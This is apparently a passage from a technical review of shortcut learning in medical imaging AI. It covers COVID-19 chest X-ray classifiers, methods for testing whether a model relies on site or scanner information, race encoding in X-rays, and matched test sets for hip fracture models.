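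The shape of the cover can also reveal the diagnosis. Dense patches in a sick lung can hide its border with the chest wall, so a segmentation program may draw the lung too small. The network then learns to associate a small or ragged cover with disease. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues checked for this on PadChest by replacing the outlines with rectangles the size of the lungs, and found no significant difference. But a rectangle fitted to each patient still shows how large the lungs are. A stricter test would put an identical cover on every image, large enough for the biggest lungs, or give each diseased image the outline of a healthy patient's lungs.

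Covering part of an image can reveal the diagnosis if the size of the covered area differs between diagnoses. Sourget and colleagues trained a network to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs with everything but the optic disc blacked out, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two diagnoses, the AUC rose to 1.0.

The uncovered part of the image may include real signs of disease. The heart lies between the lungs and fluid in the chest collects around them, so a cover that closely follows the lungs leaves an enlarged heart or fluid partly visible. The body's outline also remains visible, and a network may be able to use it to tell a child from an adult, or a patient sitting up in bed from one who is standing. Age and posture are shortcuts under the definition used here, but they are not site signatures. A high score on covered images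 does not show whether the network used signs of disease, age or posture, or site signatures.

A human reader can help check whether covered images still show signs of disease. Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident with five years' experience covered images containing 35 findings. He detected two, including an enlarged heart that the cover had left visible. This suggests that the networks were using something other than what doctors look for. The evidence is limited because there was only one reader, he was not told the view, and he also found the full images difficult.

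### Shortcuts inside the lungs

A model can pass the test and still rely on a shortcut, because the lung region also contains features that identify the site. Cropping images to the lungs does not remove those features.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested blacking out everything except the lungs as a remedy. Their data came from COVIDx, a widely used compilation of public images assembled by the developers of the COVID-Net model. In the version Dhont and colleagues used, all the images without COVID-19 came from the RSNA collection and all those with it came from five others. Four standard networks trained on the masked images had a sensitivity of 80% to 87% on the internal test set, compared with 77% to 87% on full images, and still did much worse on Spanish images. The paper concludes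 that the networks were identifying the source from overall brightness, contrast or noise rather than from lettering.

They also devised a more direct test of complete confounding. It requires two collections that each contain both diagnoses. They trained networks on COVID-19 images from COVIDx and negative images from Spain, then tested them on COVID-19 images from Spain and negative images from COVIDx. Sensitivity fell from 84–94% to 4–8%. A network that recognised COVID-19 even moderately well would not miss more than nine in ten patients when the sources were swapped.

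Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found two of the traces, sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 X-rays labelled as showing no disease, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. The network could learn only about sharpness, since there was no disease to find. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way. On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated images with and without COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three other COVID-19 collections, assembled by medical institutions, both networks had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

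### What the COVID-19 models responded to

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues that such models use. Developers seldom released their trained networks, so the team rebuilt a typical one from published descriptions and varied it. They audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. As was usual for such models, the training data combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with negative images from the NIH collection.

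The models did well on the internal test set but lost half of their predictive performance, presumably measured relative to chance, on images from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the Valencian images. The COVID-19 images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease, but the gap remained when the team counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

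Heat maps pointed to side markers, image edges and shoulders, but heat maps are only a rough guide, so the researchers edited the X-rays themselves. They swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the sick patient's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the healthy patient's score as much. In the COVID-19 collection, patients' shoulders tended to be nearer the top of the image. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These numbers come from single examples, so they show that a marker or shoulder position can change the model's output, but not how often either determines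 the diagnosis.

The team expected more uniform data to help, so they trained new models only on Valencian images, with COVID-19 cases from the region's hospitals and negative images from PadChest, which the same research group had published. These models also did well internally and badly elsewhere. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, used the same two Valencian collections, cropped to the lungs, and got an AUC of 0.96 on the internal test set and 0.63 on other sources. With German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images, the AUCs were 1.00 and 0.38, although that internal test set had only 30 images.

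Data from one region can still be useful if the same hospitals supply both diagnoses over the same months. The Valencian data were completely confounded because every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from the other, which covered a single hospital in the years before the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data that met the condition, from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. Its AUC was 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on three outside collections. Their COVIDx model scored 1.00 internally but between 0.57 and 0.61 outside, so only the Henry Ford model seems to have learned much about the disease.

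### Three published models in Leeds

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained three published model designs on COVIDx, following the method each design's developers had described, and tested them on X-rays from Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England. The models classified each image as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

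| Model | COVIDx test images | Other public images | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

The Leeds sample included images from 611 patients with COVID-19, 299 with other pneumonia and 459 with neither. Labelling every patient "COVID-19" without looking at the images would have been correct 45% of the time, and none of the three models did better.

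The study is strong evidence that the COVIDx scores were inflated, but shortcuts are only one of the reasons. COVIDx contrasts pneumonia with entirely normal lungs, whereas many of the Leeds patients without pneumonia would have had other conditions, which makes the Leeds task harder. Harkness and colleagues also object to the labels. Of the 4,305 images that COVIDx took from the RSNA collection as pneumonia, only 264 were labelled pneumonia in the original NIH data. The other 94% were not necessarily wrong, because the NIH labels are themselves unreliable, as the comparison by Cohen and colleagues showed. Harkness and colleagues also found likely shortcuts. Disk-shaped markers appeared consistently in one source of COVID-19 images, and nearly all the children's X-rays were among the images without COVID-19.

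### Were these models used on patients?

Hospitals probably seldom used the COVID-19 chest X-ray models on patients, though nobody has a complete record. DeGrave told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". Doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability. Dhont and colleagues note that two European radiology societies had also strongly advised against chest X-rays as a first-line test. COVID-Net may be the exception. The Allen School reports evidence that several hospitals installed it, but not whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. None of the audits of these models reports how many patients were harmed or misdiagnosed.

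Researchers still publish COVID-19 classifiers without testing them on images with the lungs covered. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, from 2026, describes a model that its developers tested on images from an independent hospital. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the model relied on markers, borders or areas outside the lungs.

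## Checking whether the model uses the site information it can read

Zech and colleagues' network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which showed that the X-rays contain information about the site. A pneumonia model trained on the same X-rays may not learn that information, and even if it does, its diagnoses may not depend on it. A model encodes the site if the site can be read from its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before its final step, and it relies on the site if that information changes its diagnosis. Encoding is much easier to demonstrate than reliance, and many published warnings about shortcuts are based only on evidence of encoding.

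### Two models with the same features

Suppose a network reduces each chest X-ray to two features. The first, a, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how dense the lungs look. The second, b, is 0 for images from scanner A and 1 for images from scanner B. The final step turns them into a probability p of pneumonia:

z = 6a + wb − 3

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If training sets the weight w to 0, a patient with a = 0.6 gets a probability of 0.65 on either scanner. If it sets w to 2, the same patient gets 0.65 on scanner A and 0.93 on scanner B. Both models encode the scanner perfectly in b, but only the second relies on it.

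The AUC within each scanner is the same for both models, because adding 2 to z for every image from scanner B leaves the order of those images unchanged. The harm appears when a hospital applies a threshold to the scores. The second model gives a healthy patient with a = 0.3 a score of 0.23 on scanner A and 0.69 on scanner B, so a hospital that flags scores above 0.5 would wrongly flag this patient only on scanner B. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of patients. The share of healthy patients flagged differed significantly by race in all 117 chest X-ray models, but the AUC differed significantly in only 40. Such gaps can have causes other than a shortcut, but a test of reliance should still compare sensitivity and specificity between scanners as well as the AUC.

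### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier trained on the features of a finished model. The tester freezes the model's weights, runs images from known scanners through it, trains the probe to identify the scanner from the features, and scores the probe on images from other patients. In the example, the probe would learn to read b, but it has no access to w, so its results cannot distinguish the two models.

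A high probe score doesn't show that the model learned to recognise the scanner. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested how well probes could identify the site from brain scans of 546 people at six sites, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the deepest layer of a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.95. A probe on the same layer of an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.96. A probe given only the scans themselves, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95. Rahbar recommends reporting scores for the untrained network and the raw image alongside every probe result.

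A probe can also predict the scanner from differences between the patients. If most people with pneumonia were imaged on scanner B, a probe that detects pneumonia will often predict the scanner correctly, so the tester should balance diagnoses across scanners before training the probe. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site score in the deep layers was still at least 95% of its original value.

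Probe scores also don't help a buyer choose between models. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) probed 11 pretrained networks for images of blood cells. Probes identified the scanner with near-maximum accuracy from every network, so their accuracy had almost no relation to how much performance each network lost on other datasets (a rank correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relation). This weak correlation doesn't rule out the scanner as a cause, because the scores varied so little, and the paper attributes part of the loss to an offset that each scanner adds to the features.

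A drop in performance after site information is erased from a model's features doesn't prove that the model relied on the site. In Rahbar's test on a network that outlines brain structures, removing the site information at all five stages cut the overlap with reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, whereas removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left it at 0.83. But the erasure also removed information about the anatomy, because the same features carried both.

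### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gradually vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether its errors change accordingly. They developed the method for patient attributes such as age, which can be a real risk factor for a disease, so they count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test for age and effusion (fluid around the lungs) works as follows.

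1. Train the diagnostic model, freeze it and train a probe to predict age. The probe was off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the mean age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4.
2. Retrain the model with a second output that predicts age, and multiply that output's influence on the shared features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one drives age out.
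3. Repeat with many factors. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gave 125 models.
4. For each model, measure the AUC, the age encoding (with a new probe) and how much sensitivity and specificity change with the patient's age.
5. Discard models with a poor AUC (below 0.8 here) and correlate encoding with unfairness across the rest.

The table gives the correlations, with signs arranged so that a positive number means that stronger encoding went with less fair results.

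| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | NIH X-rays | 0.22 |
| Effusion, age | NIH X-rays, selected so that patients with effusion were 11 years older | 0.67 |
| Effusion, age | NIH X-rays, ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert X-rays | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Skin images | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion models provide the clearest evidence that a probe cannot replace this test. Brown and colleagues compared models whose probes predicted age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity per decade of the patient's age was 1.6% for models trained on balanced ages and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

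The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between the encoding and the unfairness (0.18, p = 0.07), and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. But the correlation is close to the one they count as a shortcut for effusion (0.22, p = 0.02). The p-value also depends on how many models the tester trains, so training a few hundred more might have made the acne result significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but does not measure its strength.

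To test for a scanner shortcut, a developer could replace the age output with one that predicts the scanner, and compare sensitivity and specificity between scanners. The factor must change the encoding over a wide range, or the correlation is unreliable. This could be difficult for scanners, because even an untrained network retains a lot of site information.

### Comparing the weights

Shortcut testing requires retraining, which a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot do. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the finished model, its weights and images from known scanners. The tester trains a new final layer to name the scanner from the frozen features, then checks whether it weights the features in the same way as the layer that makes the diagnosis. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, u and v:

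cos(u, v) = (u · v)/(|u||v|)

In the two-feature example, a scanner layer that reads only b has weights (0, 1). The model that ignores the scanner has weights (6, 0), so its cosine with the scanner layer is 0. The model that relies on the scanner has weights (6, 2), so its cosine is 2/√40, or 0.32. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, so the method first reduces them to the combinations that vary most between images, keeping at least 50 and enough to cover 99% of the variation. It then compares the resulting cosine with those between unrelated tasks, which cluster narrowly around 0.

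The paper's main example is a network that classifies fetal ultrasound images as head, abdomen, femur or thorax with 95.8% accuracy. A new final layer could identify the scanner from this network's features with an AUC of 0.91, but its weights were nearly unrelated to those of the original layer. The two sets of weights remained nearly unrelated when the researchers trained a network on both tasks together, which raised the AUC for the scanner to 0.997.

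As a check, the researchers discarded images until most of those left for each body part came from one scanner. For example, 700 of 1,000 femur images then came from the same scanner. Networks trained on this selection showed greater alignment between the two sets of weights, especially when they had learned both tasks together, but those trained on a balanced selection did not.

The check is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Accuracy was about the same on all the selections, so the alignment is the only sign that the network had learned a shortcut. But alignment can also arise if a scanner layer trained on the skewed images learns that an image of a femur probably came from a particular machine. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish this from a shortcut. Training the scanner layer on balanced images would remove much of the ambiguity.

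The paper then applies the method to SA-SonoNet, a published model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. A new layer trained on the model's features could identify the scanner type with an AUC of 0.77, but its weights were only weakly related to those used to predict premature birth. The relation was moderate for cervical length, an established sign of risk, and for pixel spacing, the real distance that one pixel represents. The paper concludes that the prediction is decoupled from irrelevant acquisition factors. That holds for the scanner type, but pixel spacing is an acquisition setting too. The model needs pixel spacing to judge lengths in millimetres, so some use of it is legitimate, but the analysis doesn't show how much. Birth weight showed a strong relation, but it was meaningless because the layer trained to predict birth weight barely worked. A tester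 should therefore check that the new layer succeeds at its own task before interpreting its weights.

The scanner can affect a patient's score even when the cosine is low. Suppose scanner B sharpens its images, which raises the apparent lung density a by 0.1. The model with w = 0 then gives the patient from the example a score of 0.77 on scanner B instead of 0.65. The new layer can still identify the scanner from b alone, so the cosine stays at 0. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* would call this a shift in the features and not a shortcut, but the patient's score still changes. The cosine also depends on the scale of the features. If b were 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the second model would give the same diagnoses with a weight of 0.2 on b, and the cosine would fall from 0.32 to 0.03.

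### Self-reported race in X-rays

The best-known example of unexpected information in medical images is patients' race, which radiologists generally consider impossible to identify from chest X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 in internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections.

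The researchers tried to explain the result and largely failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. On X-rays with no recorded disease, the networks still reached an AUC of 0.94. One ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly full performance, and the networks could still predict race from images filtered until a radiologist could not recognise them as X-rays. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases did lower the AUC considerably, to 0.75. Differences in disease may have contributed more than the other controls suggest, or the balanced training set may have been smaller, which could also have lowered the AUC.

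Gichoya and colleagues argue that local imaging habits don't explain how the networks predict race, because the networks worked at other hospitals and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of device. Neither result excludes habits that hospitals share. If patients of one race have bedside X-rays more often everywhere, a network that recognises the bedside view can predict race both at a new hospital and within a single hospital.

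A later paper by Lotter (*Nature Communications*, 2024), cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), reports that acquisition parameters influence how well AI recognises race in chest X-rays. It also reports that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model wrongly declares patients of some groups healthy more often than others. The second finding is relevant to whether a diagnostic model uses acquisition information, because it concerns the model's errors. These findings do not show that acquisition explains all of the racial signal, some of which may come from the patients' bodies.

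Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show what the images contain, but not what a diagnostic model encodes, let alone uses. They say that they establish no new disparities in performance, but also that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not support the second claim. Brown and colleagues' test on diagnosing enlarged hearts does support it, but only for that diagnosis and for Black and White patients from one collection. Some of the models in that test were fairer than the original model and just as accurate.

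### Foundation models for chest X-rays

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on many images, which others then adapt to particular diagnoses. Often they freeze its weights and train only a small classifier on its features. The classifier then determines whether the diagnosis relies on any site information those features encode. Two hospitals could train pneumonia classifiers on the same foundation model, and only one of the classifiers might rely on scanner information, so each classifier needs its own test.

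There is plenty of evidence that models encode site information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each one treated as most similar to a given X-ray. The models' agreement depended more on the collection an X-ray came from and on its view than on the disease it showed. The researchers also moved classifiers from one foundation model to another with hardly any loss of AUC. A classifier that relies on the scanner could keep that shortcut when moved, and an AUC measured on the same collections would not reveal it.

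In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present free software that runs many shortcut detectors on a model's features. They tried 13 detectors on features from several networks, including the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO. On CheXpert images, between six and eight detectors flagged a shortcut for patients' sex. But three of the 13 also flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none, and without those three the count fell to between three and five out of ten. The software defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the diagnosis is known. This report calls that encoding, so even if all the detectors flagged a shortcut, that would not show that a classifier uses the information. The study covered sex, age and race but not hospitals or scanners.

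Researchers have tested reliance more directly in vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked several of these models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each image for one with the opposite label. A model that read the images perfectly would change every answer. One model answered yes to every question, and four others gave the same answer after the swap to about half the questions they had first answered correctly. Some of the unchanged answers may be misreadings of the second image, but a medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, more than two of the models that received the X-rays.

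Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, varied the text instead and found that it dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence. Irrelevant reports swayed the answers, and small changes in the wording of a question could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These experiments show that the models rely on the accompanying text. Finding out whether such models also rely on the hospital, the device or a word printed on the X-ray requires a separate test that changes that feature while keeping the lungs and the question the same.

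## Matching patients in the test set: the hip fracture models

A hospital that has only a model's scores and its own patient records can't compare weights or retrain the network, but it can test for shortcuts by matching patients in the test set. It pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age who came through the same department and was imaged on the same scanner. If the model relies on the department or the scanner instead of detecting the disease, it can't tell the two apart. Badgeley and colleagues built a matched test set for hip fractures, and their own model did no better on it than guessing.

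### What a hip X-ray reveals

The team collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken of 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals between 2008 and 2016, on 12 machines from four manufacturers. Of these, 779 (3%) had a fracture label. The image headers and clinical notes supplied five facts about each patient (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician, the priority of the order and the waiting times.

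The researchers trained one image model to predict fracture and one for each of these 19 variables. All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the type of scanner, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture. The models could therefore predict an order's priority from the X-ray about as well as they could predict a fracture. The perfect score for the scanner is a little less impressive than it looks, because the team usually kept only the two most common values of variables that had many.

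Most of the 19 variables were also associated with fracture, so the team tried to predict fracture from them without the image. The hospital variables alone gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model, and adding the image gave no improvement. Staff have already acted on their suspicions before a patient is X-rayed, so the records of what they did predict fracture well.

However, adding the image to the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, so the image was not entirely redundant. The extra information was not necessarily the fracture itself. The department was missing from the records of 8,005 images, about a third of the total, and the image may have helped fill such gaps. Oddly, the patient and hospital variables together did slightly worse than the hospital variables alone, which is a reason not to rely much on differences of a few hundredths.

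### Choosing the controls

To build a matched test set, a tester needs a measure of how different two patients are. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's dissimilarity, which can combine numbers and categories. For a number such as age, the difference between two patients is divided by the range of ages in the data. For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the two patients have the same value and 1 if they do not. The dissimilarity is the average over all n variables:

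d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

Suppose an 84-year-old woman broke her hip in a fall, and the hospital X-rayed her on scanner A. Ages in the data span 80 years. Three healthy patients are available as controls, for comparison with her.

| Control | Age | Sex | Recent fall | Scanner | Dissimilarity on age and sex | Dissimilarity on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | Woman | No | B | 0.05 | 0.53 |
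| Q | 52 | Man | Yes | A | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| R | 68 | Woman | Yes | A | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A tester who matches on age and sex picks P. A model that simply gives higher scores to images from scanner A then ranks the fracture patient above her control and appears to have detected the fracture. A tester who matches on all four variables picks R, and the same model gives both women the same score. Matching on the scanner makes a equal to b in the formula for the site-only baseline, (1 + a − b)/2, so the baseline falls to 0.5.

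The team selected controls without replacement, so each healthy image could be used only once. If the next fracture patient is a 70-year-old woman who also fell and was also imaged on scanner A, R is almost identical to her but already taken. The best remaining match is Q, a man 18 years younger, with a dissimilarity of 0.31. Matches get worse as the suitable controls run out. Mount Sinai's test data had 5,763 images without a fracture and 207 with one, so there were plenty of controls to choose from.

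### The results at Mount Sinai

Badgeley and colleagues drew four test sets. Each contained the same 207 fracture images and about 200 controls, chosen either at random or by matching on progressively more variables. The counts of wrongly flagged images come from the study's preprint, which gives the last AUC as 0.53 in a table and 0.52 in the text.

| How the controls were chosen | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Controls wrongly flagged | Patients | Scanners |
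|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 49 of 209 | 275 | 10 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 68 of 198 | 252 | 9 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 95 of 209 | 217 | 8 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 128 of 204 | 186 | 6 |

The fracture images are the same in every row, so the model's scores for them don't change and its sensitivity stays close to 75%. The decline comes entirely from the controls. The model flagged 23% of randomly chosen healthy images, but 63% of healthy images from patients whom the hospital had handled like fracture patients.

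Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC. A developer who balanced only those two variables, which are often the only ones available, would have concluded that the model was sound. Adding symptoms to the match also, by chance, evened out the fracture rate on the two most heavily used scanners, so part of the AUC's drop to 0.67 may come from the scanner rather than the patients' falls or pain.

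Half the images in a matched test set show the disease, so its results exaggerate how often a flag is correct. With random controls, 76% of the images that the model flagged had a fracture. In the full test data, where 3% of all images had a fracture, 9% of the flagged images did.

### How far the result reaches

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. The conclusion is convincing for this model, but the model had little chance of learning to predict fracture any other way. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used a frozen network pretrained on everyday photographs to extract 2,048 features. They reduced these to ten principal components, the ten combinations of features that varied most across the images, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to those ten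 numbers.

Hip X-rays differ most in the equipment used to take them. The type of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. A fracture may change only a thin line in one part of the image, and much of that detail probably disappeared when the team shrank the image or was in the 32% of the variation that the ten components left out. The model also had only 572 fracture images to learn from. Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge these limits and explain that they wanted to train and compare many models quickly, not to build the best one. The study shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 almost entirely by using context, but it provides little evidence of how common this is among networks trained specifically to find fractures.

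The labels are another weakness, because a text program inferred them from the radiologist's report. Each report covered several images, so some images with a fracture label may not show the fracture. Such errors lower the AUC in every row of the table and cannot explain why it drops from one row to the next. Missed fractures among the controls could explain a little of the drop, since fractures are more likely to be missed in old people who have fallen, and matching selects such people as controls.

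### Counting the same fact twice

A doctor who uses such a model may count the patient's age or fall twice, like the bedside view in the earlier pneumonia example. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a Naive Bayes calculation, which treats the image score and the context as independent pieces of evidence:

odds after = odds before × L(image) × L(context)

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that score or context is among patients with a fracture than among those without. For comparison, the team trained a joint model on both the image and the context, which could learn how much the two overlap.

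| Context | Context alone | Naive Bayes with the image score | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Assuming independence lowered the AUC by a small but statistically significant amount, and adding the image score still improved on the context alone. But the AUC can understate the problem of double counting, because it measures only the order of the patients, and double counting mainly distorts their probabilities. If the image score only repeats what the doctor already knows about every patient, the order stays the same and so does the AUC.

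Double counting may do more harm to patients who seem unlikely to have a fracture. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a younger man's context divides his odds by 4. His probability is then 0.8%, and double counting lowers it to 0.2%. Guidelines that Badgeley and colleagues cite recommend an MRI scan when the X-ray is negative but the doctor still strongly suspects a fracture. If a low score merely reflects the patient's age, the doctor could drop that suspicion in one of the few younger patients who do have a fracture.

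Doctors do seem to reason this way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists received AI predictions, additional information about the patient, or both. The patient information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight, which would offset some of the double counting. In the paper's 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The AI would then have to be right on its own, so a hospital would still need to know whether the AI relies on context.

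### A model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matched test on a much stronger model from Australia. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained it on a decade of X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and reported an AUC of 0.994 in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). In the matched test, its AUC was 0.99 with random controls and 0.99 (0.98 to 1.0) with fully matched controls. Two of the model's developers, William Gale and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, also co-wrote the matching study, so the test was not independent.

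Badgeley and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two models behaved so differently:

- The Adelaide team first trained a small network to find the neck of the thigh bone and cropped the X-ray to that area, which removed the borders and most of the markers.
- The cropped image measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so fine fracture lines remained visible.
- The Adelaide labels were better. They drew on surgical records as well as radiology reports, and a radiologist reviewed the cases on which an early version of the model disagreed with them. Gale and colleagues estimate that this raised the accuracy of the labels from about 95% to over 99.9%.
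- About 12% of the Adelaide training images showed a fracture, compared with 3% at Mount Sinai, and there were more than twice as many images.
- Fracture was less strongly associated with the hospital variables in Adelaide, where all the test patients came from the emergency department.

These differences occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. One result from Gale and colleagues suggests that resolution was not decisive. They also tried pretrained networks that needed smaller images, and the AUC of these networks was only 0.035 lower on the images used to choose settings. That would put their AUC at roughly 0.96, still far above Mount Sinai's 0.78.

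The matched test was weaker in Adelaide because the records contained fewer variables to match on. They did not include scanner type, the variable that was easiest to identify from Mount Sinai's images. The 0.99 alone therefore does not show whether the Adelaide model relied on the equipment.

The Adelaide data avoid much of this problem because Gale and colleagues split each pelvic X-ray into two images, one for each hip. A patient with a broken right hip therefore usually contributes an unbroken left hip to the same test set, from the same exposure on the same scanner. The two hips share all patient and hospital characteristics, including any that nobody recorded.

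A model that knew only such shared facts but used them perfectly would score every fracture patient above everyone else, but it would have to give both hips of a patient the same score. The test set contained 348 broken hips and about 3,000 unbroken ones. If 300 of the unbroken hips belonged to fracture patients, this model would tie on a tenth of all pairs of one broken and one unbroken hip, and its AUC would be 0.95. It could reach 0.994 only if there were fewer than about 40 such unbroken hips. Gale and colleagues do not give the number, but in a later Adelaide test set 2,490 X-rays yielded 4,577 hips, so most patients contributed both. The real model must have used something that differs between a patient's two hips, most likely the fracture, although a technologist who centres the beam on the painful side would also create a difference.

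Testers can deliberately use the same idea for any paired body part. They compare each patient's diseased side only with that patient's healthy side, and count how often the diseased side gets the higher score.

### From Adelaide to Stanford

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, ran three further tests on the Adelaide model. In the first, five radiologists read 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. Their combined AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.994 for the model. The scoring favoured the model somewhat, because a radiologist's answer of "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as no fracture. When these answers were counted as fractures, the radiologists' AUC was 0.985.

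The second test used 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the AUC in Adelaide. But the model found only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% in Adelaide, because its scores for many Stanford fractures were below the threshold of 0.62. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, explains that the team had set this threshold on the development images to match the sensitivity of the best human reader. To find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 88%.

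The sample is small, with 10 of 40 fractures missed, but the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity, about 59% to 87%, lies entirely below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that the loss would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold. They do not establish the cause. Differences in equipment, image processing or patients could have lowered the scores. The loss did not show in either the matched AUC or the external AUC, so researchers running a matched test should also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use.

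The third test was an audit, a systematic search for the kinds of case on which a model fails. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and counts a correct diagnosis as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because such a process is likely to fail later. By that standard, many of the Mount Sinai model's correct answers would also count as errors.

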